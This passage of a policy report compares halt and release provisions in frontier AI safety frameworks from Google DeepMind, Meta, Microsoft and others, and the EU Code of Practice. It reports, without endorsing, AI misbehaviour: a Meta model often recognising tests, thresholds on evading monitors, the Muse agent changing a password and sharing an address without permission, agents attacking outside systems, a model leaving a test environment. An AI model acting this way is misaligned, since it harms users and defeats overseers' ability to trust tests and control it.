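AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) contains the February 2025 text. If the available safeguards might not be sufficient, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until it can apply adequate ones. The first version lacked this exit condition. But "may involve" makes the hold optional, so Google DeepMind could comply without stopping anything and no longer needed the first version's alternative after "or". The company also removed the guarantee that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security. This was the most damaging change, because the hold was meant to secure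 that result.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, omits the sentence, which had permitted a hold but not required one. The deletion therefore removed the only explicit reference to stopping development, but not a duty to stop. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, calls it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet" and does not mention the deletion.

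| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Release rule for a model at a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The company "would" hold deployment or development, or use additional protocols | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a hold | A governance body must approve the safety case before general availability |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No hold sentence | The same approval before any external deployment |
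| 3.1, April 2026 | No hold sentence | The same approval, which now also covers the assessment of remaining risk |

In December 2025, METR still counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. For version 3.0 of the framework, this classification is defensible only as an inference from the criteria for acceptable risk.

### What counts as acceptable risk

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind summarised when it would consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". A model below every critical capability level (CCL) qualifies automatically. A model that has reached a misuse CCL qualifies if its safeguards against misuse have reduced the risk enough and its weights are secure enough.

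The first of these conditions applies only to external deployment, so the company can keep training a model whose misuse filters don't work. Only inadequate security could make further training unacceptable, and even then the framework does not explicitly require training to stop. Google DeepMind may also accept security below the level it recommends, for instance if that level matches the protection other developers give to similar models.

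Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "if, for example", which allowed Google DeepMind to accept a model on other grounds. The company removed "for example" in version 3.1. This makes the rule much stricter, although the company still judges whether each condition is met.

The release rule has broadened since version 2.0. That version required an approved safety case only before general availability, so a limited release to selected customers could have gone ahead without one. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to every external deployment and to some internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. Version 3.1 relaxed the rule slightly by letting a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, skip the full capability assessment if the governance body would accept the risk even for a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

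### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack on that scale with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the second if it is good enough at evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

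A model at a TCL, like one at a CCL, needs the governance body's approval before external deployment, but it does not need a safety case. Under version 3.0, a model just below the weapons CCL would have passed automatically. The company now has to find the model's remaining risk acceptable before releasing it, so more models could be held back. The TCLs do not add a stop to training.

### The six questions for version 3.1

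1. What triggers it? A finding that a model has reached a TCL or CCL brings the release rule into effect. An alert leads only to analysis and a response plan.
2. What does it stop? It stops external deployment and, for the thresholds on AI research and loss of control, high-risk internal use. It stops training only by implication, if security is inadequate.
3. Who decides? "The appropriate governance function" decides. Version 2.0 gave three councils as examples of who might approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but it is one paragraph long and names no one. An outsider cannot tell whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for launching the product.
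4. When may work resume? Release may go ahead once the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind gives no figure for this, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". There is no exit condition for a halt in training.
5. How firmly is it worded? The release rule is firm: deployments "take place only after" approval. On training, the company states when it may continue but not that it will otherwise stop.
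6. What exceptions does it allow? Besides the one for low-risk releases, there is a broad allowance for rivals. If similar public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk of misuse.

Google DeepMind can treat a rival's weak safeguards as one factor in an ordinary risk assessment without telling anyone. This is looser than OpenAI's equivalent provision, which requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards better than the rival's.

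In the two-month case, the company would probably have to postpone next week's launch, unless a rival had already released a similar model with weak filters. Its programmers could keep using the model, because version 3.1 requires no extra misuse safeguards for internal use at the weapons threshold. On a natural reading of the criteria, the company should delay the larger training run until it has better security, but it could go ahead if it judged its present security adequate. Under version 1.0, it would have had to hold the run or otherwise ensure that no further model reached the threshold without proper security.

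### Aims and commitments

The first version disappointed some readers. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "quite disappointing" if nothing more was to follow for months, but expressed hope that the company had rushed it out before the Seoul summit and would soon publish something stronger.

Version 1.0 is disappointing partly because much of it states aims rather than commitments. Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, so for the first months the provision for putting work on hold described a system that the company was still building.

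The later versions partly answer this criticism. Google DeepMind now writes that it conducts an assessment before a model's first external deployment and releases the model only after approval, which are effectively commitments. But it still says only that it "aim[s]" to share relevant information with governments in one of the most serious cases, when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

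The rules have also become harder to check because the company has removed most of the numbers. Version 2.0 dropped the testing intervals. The lower threshold for AI research was tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in version 1.0 and roughly doubling the pace of AI progress in version 2.0. Since version 3.0, it has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The threshold for help with cyberattacks was once a tenfold reduction in their cost or the resources they require, and is now "sufficient uplift" to cause additional severe harm.

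Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest treatment, and a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack matters only if it leads to more harm. But an outsider could at least argue about whether a model had cut costs tenfold, while whether its help is "sufficient" depends on a forecast of harm that only the company makes. The criticism of version 1.0 was fair. The release rule has since become a real commitment, but its trigger is vaguer.

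### Published responses to alerts on Gemini models

Several of Google's Gemini models have reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the first known case was version 2.0. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how AI companies test for dangerous abilities, records a model that crossed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1" without reaching the level itself.

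Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the newer model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor but still did not give attackers enough help to reach the CCL. Google DeepMind's stated response was to "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain".

This is consistent with the framework, which does not require the company to put work on hold when a model reaches an alert threshold or to publish its response plan. But nobody outside the company can tell from that sentence which safeguards it added, whether it changed the alert threshold or who approved the plan. Successive models have now fallen between the alert threshold and the CCL. In that range, version 1.0 would have required a hold or an effective substitute if the safeguards were not ready.

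Google has not always published its safety findings by the time of release either. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without its safety report, and that Google would not say directly whether it had given the model to American or British government testers. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case before general availability if a model had reached a CCL, but without the report the public could not know whether that rule applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

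Google was more forthcoming about Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against CCLs and TCLs, and covers outside testing and the strength of the misuse safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomes the report's 217 pages but complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant. He also notes that the summary of the frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

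Version 3.1 has no general rule for cases where an assessment cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Its criteria apply when an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached one, and Google DeepMind does not say whether that covers these cases. OpenAI's framework had the same gap in the case of Astra.

Google held back the general release of Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the company at first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders and was improving guardrails before a wider launch. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas in which Google wanted stronger safeguards: misuse, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments where the model runs.

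The same article quotes Google's plan to give those defenders and its own teams a version of the model without cyber guardrails. Version 3.1 permits both because a small private release can count as low-risk and internal use needs no additional safeguards against cyber misuse. Google delayed the public launch while its own staff worked with this version.

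## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other signatories of the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other signatories wrote theirs after promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Nine of them had published a framework by December 2025. In their frameworks, Meta, Microsoft, G42 and Magic promised to stop development in some circumstances. Amazon, xAI and Naver promised only to withhold a model from release, and Cohere and Nvidia promised neither.

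### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit that was the signatories' deadline. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) set out three levels of risk and what it would do at each.

| Level | What Meta has found | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development | A small number of experts |
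| High | The model gives significant help with a threat scenario but does not enable one | Does not release the model | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Releases the model | Depends on the release plan |

Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. This wording was as firm as Anthropic's at the time, but Meta's critical level was much harder to reach.

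Meta started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to threat scenarios, the events that could lead to them. One catastrophe was the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills, and one scenario leading to it was a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Most developers start instead from a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Meta argued that its approach would keep it from "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it had a particular ability.

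The word "uniquely" greatly narrows the trigger. Suppose Meta's model could get novices past the hardest step in making a weapon, but so could a rival's model or a hired graduate student. Because Meta's model would not be the only way past that step, Meta could rate it high instead of critical. It would then have to withhold the model but could go on training it.

Meta also counted only catastrophes that were "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring them about with existing tools and resources. On a literal reading, those tools include other companies' models, so a danger could drop out of the framework once a careless rival had made it possible. The definition could therefore have a similar effect to OpenAI's explicit clause on rivals, but without the conditions OpenAI attaches.

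If a model uniquely enabled a scenario, Meta would pause development while it looked for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to the framework, repeat its tests and rate the model again, so the model might not stay at the critical level. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations.

This procedure is reasonable because each scenario covers only part of the path to a catastrophe. A model that can design a pathogen is less dangerous if nobody can produce the pathogen. Meta would also pause as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario, without waiting to be sure. But while a very expensive model sat unused, Meta would have an incentive to find remaining barriers, and most weapons plots face some further obstacle that it could find.

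*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the commitment as "very high-level" and suggested that the threshold for cyberattacks was very high. The second criticism was fair. One of the cyber scenarios required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art defences, from start to finish and without human help, although many real targets are much easier to attack.

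Under this version, the company in the two-month case would probably rate its model as high risk, since its filters can mitigate the risk once they are ready. It would postpone the launch and could continue training. The several hundred programmers would probably lose access to the model, because Meta limited access at the high level to a core research team. They could keep using it under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current rules.

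### Meta's 2026 rewrite

Meta replaced this framework on 7 April 2026 with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to its change log, the action at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the action at the high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new version also omits the sentence "we will stop development".

This looks like a retreat, but Meta still has a halt provision. A model now reaches the critical level in either of two ways:

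- Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers build tools around it.
- Deploying it could uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

In both cases Meta "will only continue development" once it has completed its risk assessments and has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta therefore has to stop development until it meets these conditions. It explains that work would stop in practice because protecting such a model means restricting access to its weights so tightly that the wider team could not continue developing it.

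Several changes make the new version stricter. "Substantially contribute" means being a "material factor" in an outcome, a much lower bar than "uniquely enabling", which means being an "essential controlling factor". To meet the exit condition, Meta must now have working safeguards, whereas before it only had to identify them. Meta now defines "net new" by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI, so a danger can still count as new after a rival releases a model that poses it. The main scenario for attacks on networks now assumes defences that are typical for the target, not the best available. Meta also added loss of human control as a third area of risk.

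Other parts of the text are loosely worded. The table of thresholds allows Meta to develop a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the condition in the main text. Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", as it did in version 1.1. Oddly, neither version applies this qualification to high-risk models, so on paper Meta can cite cost as a reason for weaker protection only for the more dangerous models.

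On balance, version 2 commits Meta to more than version 1.1 did, despite the softer labels. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "more rigorous", which is mostly fair, but it does not mention that version 2 drops the word "Stop".

Version 2 also handles incomplete evidence better than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it before running harder tests. For loss of control, it counts against a model if Meta "cannot rule out" that the model can evade its monitors. Both rules put the burden on Meta to show that the model is safe enough.

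Meta's safeguards may not have to be very good. As an example of what it would accept for biology, Meta gives a refusal rate of at least 80% on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. A model could meet the second threshold while answering up to 60% of the questions from someone using those methods. Meta says it may require stronger safeguards for more capable models, and it deserves some credit for publishing a number, which OpenAI's framework does not require.

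Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level. One passage of Meta's framework lets either of them approve a deployment, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The chief AI officer supervises the director. Meta's board oversees compliance in general but has no vote on individual models.

Under version 2, the company in the two-month case would again have to postpone the launch. It might also have to stop further work on the model, because Meta's critical level for biology covers a model that could contribute to an attack before release, for example if its weights were stolen. The larger training run would produce a different model, which would need its own assessment. It is unclear whether the programmers could keep using the current model. Meta defines "deployment" to include use by its own staff, so the general rule would bar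 their use, but the biology rule bars only external deployment.

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, a model it released on 8 April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model was within safe margins in every category. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had never seen a model recognise so often that it was being tested. Meta's framework lists this ability among those that could prevent the company from judging a model's safety before deployment. Meta found early evidence that the ability affected a small number of alignment tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and decided that this was not a reason to withhold the model.

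That decision was consistent with the framework, because a model that recognises tests is rated high only if it can also consistently change its behaviour to please its testers and hide this from its monitors, or if Meta cannot rule that out. But the more often a model recognises tests, the less Meta can learn about its behaviour in use from the tests that trigger a halt.

### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026). Muse is an agent that operates apps and software for its users. The delay had no obvious connection to these thresholds. Zuckerberg added that Meta had not called on everyone else to delay before it would do so itself.

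The remark was pointed because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace only days earlier, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026). Zuckerberg thought each company should take as long as it needed to train its own models safely. He argued that companies have good commercial reasons to do so, because people will not want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company faces heavy liability if its model causes harm.

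The way the delay reportedly ended makes those incentives look less reliable. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Zuckerberg feared losing ground to a 14-person startup that had released a popular agent. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting told the newspaper that he declared Muse ready despite the risks. In recent tests, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched it on 8 September, and it later gave a user's address to a seller without asking. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from the startup had led to the release and pointed to the months of delay.

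Both sides agree that Meta delayed Muse but disagree about why it stopped waiting. The framework probably did not require the delay, since an unwanted password change is far from catastrophic, and Zuckerberg did not cite the framework as a reason. Under the framework, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and his director approve deployments, and Zuckerberg has no role. But if the newspaper's account is right, Zuckerberg made the launch decision, even though Wang knew of the safety concerns. That decision concerned a product launch, not a finding of critical risk, but it is hard to believe that Zuckerberg would leave a more important decision to someone else.

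### Microsoft, G42 and Magic: promises to stop development

METR quoted the wording of the other eight frameworks in December 2025. The companies may have revised them since.

| Company | What stops | Key wording | When work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | "we will pause development and deployment" | When mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
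| G42 | Development if security is inadequate, and deployment if other safeguards are | Development "must be paused"; deployment "must be restricted" | By implication, when the model has the required safeguards |
| Magic | Development | "we will halt further model development" | When tests for dangerous capabilities are ready |
| Amazon | Deployment | "we will not deploy the model" | When Amazon has put additional safeguards in place |
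| xAI | Deployment, by implication | An answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20" on restricted questions | When the system meets the criterion |
| Naver | Deployment | Systems "should not be deployed" | By implication, when safeguards have proved effective |
| Nvidia | Nothing definite | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Not stated |
| Cohere | Nothing | None | Not applicable |

Microsoft's pause commitment is the broadest in the table. It covers both development and deployment, and applies to any risk that the company identifies while using the framework and "cannot sufficiently mitigate". The pause would last until mitigation practices advance enough to address the risk. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it aims to keep each model's risk after safeguards at medium, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. This could reasonably be treated as the exit condition.

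Like the Seoul commitments, Microsoft's promise to pause is weakened by the word "cannot", because it applies only if the company cannot mitigate the risk. The model in the two-month case would be high risk, because it gives real help with a known weapon to someone with a scientific education. But the safeguards will be ready in two months, so Microsoft could argue that it can mitigate the risk and that the promise does not apply. The launch should still wait under the rule that the remaining risk must be no more than medium, but training might not have to.

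G42's rule, which sets a separate stop for each missing safeguard, is narrower and easier to apply. The company in the two-month case lacks both safeguards, so it would postpone the launch and stop improving the model. The larger training run could still go ahead, because it would produce another model and G42's wording covers only the model with inadequate security. The programmers could also keep using the model, since G42's deployment safeguards are for products it deploys externally.

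G42 may also skip close testing of a model if an outside organisation's model scores higher on the relevant public benchmarks and is definitely below a danger threshold. G42 then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but it means that whether G42 halts depends on the quality of the outside organisation's tests.

Magic made an unusual promise to stop development if it lacked tests for dangerous capabilities. Once one of its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, at the end of a training run, Magic would have to add a full system of these tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development. This guards against the problem METR raised in 2023, that poor tests may never trigger a pause. Magic's commitment is weaker when a model is actually dangerous. If a model passes a "red-line",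 Magic will adopt safety measures that include delaying or pausing development only "in the worst case".

### Amazon, xAI and Naver: promises about release

Amazon tests a model again after adding safeguards. If the model still meets a danger threshold and the safeguards do not adequately reduce the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until the company has "identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards". This promise is clear, and its exit condition is better than Microsoft's because it requires the safeguards to be in place. In the two-month case, Amazon would have to postpone the launch.

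Amazon makes no similar promise about development, which is a serious omission for one danger it tracks, automated AI research. A model that can automate AI research is dangerous mainly when the company that built it uses it, which the company can do without releasing it. Amazon would apply security measures to such a model, but METR found no condition under which it would stop training one. The promise Amazon does make covers only models it developed, not other companies' models that it offers to customers.

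xAI uses numbers where other companies use adjectives. It will accept the risk of deploying a system that answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The system must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can understand these criteria, and a failed test is harder to explain away than a judgement about "sufficient" safeguards.

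But the numbers measure how a system behaves on a particular set of questions, and are weak evidence of how much harm it could do if someone got past its refusals. The honesty criterion is also very lenient, as a system that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Meta has a similar criterion, with a minimum score of 40% on the same test. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, and the criteria apply only to deployment. Infobae reports that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, backed the September calls for a slowdown, but the company's framework, at least as METR quoted it, would not have slowed its training.

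Naver, a South Korean internet company, wrote that "we should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". The word "should" makes this a statement of principle more than a promise. Naver also aimed to test its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, but it did not say that a bad result would stop training.

### Cohere and Nvidia: no promise to stop

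METR counts Nvidia among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Nvidia does not state any. Nvidia is more specific about access. It will at first restrict a frontier model's weights to essential staff, and one of its tools limits customers' ability to retrain models without safeguards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that companies should not release products unless they are confident of their safety. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Huang sees little need for new regulation or a slowdown, because people build AI systems and can therefore control them.

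Cohere has neither kind of halt condition. Its framework mainly covers everyday harms from business software, including malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and describes filters, human review and security controls to address them. Cohere may never build a model that could cause a catastrophe, and would then have little need for a halt provision. But it agreed at Seoul to set out how it would act if a model's risks became intolerable, and its framework does not do so.

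### Stopping work on a model with open weights

A halt provision works differently for a company that publishes its models' weights, as Meta did for years with Llama. Muse Spark is proprietary, a change that *Life After Llama* calls a significant loss for developers, but Meta's 2026 framework still provides for open releases. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed models, although it has far less control over a model once people have downloaded it.

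A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, block users or withdraw the model, as Anthropic promised to do under version 2.2 of its policy. It can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. If Meta discovered a danger after an open release, it could "stop development" itself, but anyone with a copy could continue to develop the model by training it further or connecting it to better tools.

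Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without its filters and can use further training to remove the refusals built into it. Two more months of work on the filters might make a hosted model safe enough to launch, but would do almost nothing to make an open model safer.

Any effective halt therefore has to come before the release, and the company has to predict what other people will later do with the model. When Meta tests a model for open release, it assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the greatest capability anyone could get out of it.

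Meta tests its models with the tools available at the time. Better tools may appear a year later, and a model that Meta correctly rated moderate could then belong at the high level. Microsoft reassesses its models at least every six months to catch such gains in capability, and could restrict a hosted model that had become too capable. Meta promises to update its published safety report when circumstances materially change its assessment, but it cannot withdraw an open model after release, so the update would serve only as a public warning.

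Releasing a model openly also has safety benefits. Meta argues that outside researchers can inspect an open model and assess its abilities, which should improve testing across the field. But their findings would mostly help with the next model, since a flaw in the published one would remain in every copy.

Meta could often avoid a stop by changing its release plans. One of the ways a model can reach the critical level applies only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model that is too dangerous to release openly may be acceptable behind a paid interface, where Meta can filter its answers and block abusive users. Meta could then keep the weights private and continue development, which would be sensible if the weights were secure. The provision is therefore more likely to prevent an open release than to stop a training run.

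### Signatories without a framework

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025, ten months after their deadline. METR listed six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

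These companies have to write a halt provision because they agreed to publish the framework by a fixed date. Some could argue that they don't have to apply one, since the commitments cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and they don't build any.

All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, are on METR's list, so none of them had published a halt clause in a framework by then. The list does not show whether DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that never signed at Seoul had published one. DeepSeek signed the Chinese domestic commitments, but a shared statement does not replace a company's own account of what would make it stop.

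## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws: duties to withhold or restrict a model

The Seoul commitments gave public authorities no power over companies that broke them. The European Union and some American states have since passed laws on frontier models. The EU's rules come closest to a legal duty to stop, partly through a voluntary code that most of the large Western developers have signed. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide whether it includes a halt provision.

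### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article does not set a point at which the provider must stop work.

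The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is intended as a guide for showing compliance with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on it for this purpose. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

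The Code is voluntary, but a provider that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under Article 55 of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a provider may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Signing does not guarantee that a company is within the law, since even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies.

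OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains the halt provision. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

### Commitment 4: proceeding only if the risk is acceptable

The halt provision is in Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A signatory sets criteria for acceptable systemic risk and proceeds only if it decides that its model meets them.

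The signatory writes the criteria itself. For each risk, it must normally define tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the criteria.

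When the signatory applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin "appropriate" for the risk. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. The Code does not specify a size for the margin, which is understandable after Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold margin. As a result, the AI Office has little besides the company's explanation to judge whether a margin is appropriate.

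Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable before going on. In particular, it must take these steps:

- Withhold the model from the market, restrict its availability (for example through the licence or limits on use), withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
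- Put safety or security measures in place.
- Identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

On paper, Commitment 4 is broader than most of the companies' own provisions. It covers development and use as well as release, and a forecast of unacceptable risk is enough to trigger it. The restriction ends when a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. There is no exception for when a competitor acts carelessly, although a signatory could try to write one into its criteria.

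Several companies have therefore accepted more obligations under the Code than in their own frameworks. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks make promises only about release. Google signed the Code, which allows it to continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and shortly afterwards Google DeepMind dropped the sentence about a hold from its own framework.

The rule restricts development less than it appears to. The steps for stopping all concern the market, and a pause in training follows only from the general rule. A signatory must complete the full assessment only before placing a model on the market and when later changes call for an update. During development, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses and justifies in its framework. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, training will continue.

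The company also decides whether to proceed. Before release, it must send the AI Office a Model Report that argues in detail that the risks are acceptable, states the conditions under which that argument would fail, and explains how the company decided to proceed. Its framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders such as governments influence the decision, so a company can comply by stating that they have no influence.

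In the two-month case, the company would have to postpone next week's launch because it lacks the filters and the security that its own tier requires. Its programmers could keep using the model only if the company judged the risk from internal use, considered separately, to be acceptable, which would be hard to argue while thieves could steal the weights. The larger training run would produce a different model, but if the company could foresee the same unacceptable risk from it, the company would have to address that risk before proceeding.

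### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

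Article 93 of the Act is the closest equivalent to a halt provision outside the company's control. It allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers.

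By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or restricted any model under these powers, but it has asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents had attacked outside systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

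The inquiry has raised the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes.

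Even on the official's reading, the Commission cannot act against a dangerous model that stays contained until the company wants to sell it in Europe. Signatories promise under Commitment 4 to stop developing a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the Commission would have great difficulty enforcing that promise before release. It can influence training indirectly, because a company that depends on European customers has a reason not to spend heavily on a model it may be unable to offer them.

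The Commission may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon alone is 217 pages long, so the unit will probably have to accept much of what it reads without checking it.

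### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Some companies have written separate documents for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the public summary of the framework that the Code requires and the framework that California requires.

The document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than the Preparedness Framework's for severe harm, so OpenAI has to consider dangers that would be too small to count under the older framework.

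For most risks, OpenAI defines three tiers. The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely match the Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI left out the requirement to halt further development. Instead, if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that OpenAI would not approve further development if the risk were unacceptable, but OpenAI does not state this.

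The document is also narrower than Commitment 4 in which deployments it covers. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally. It applies them to internal deployment only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades human oversight. The document does not seem to cover an employee's misuse of an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

OpenAI also writes that it has, "out of an abundance of caution", treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A rule requiring this would have settled Astra's status on 7 August instead of 1 September. But OpenAI gives it as an example of past practice and does not commit to doing it again.

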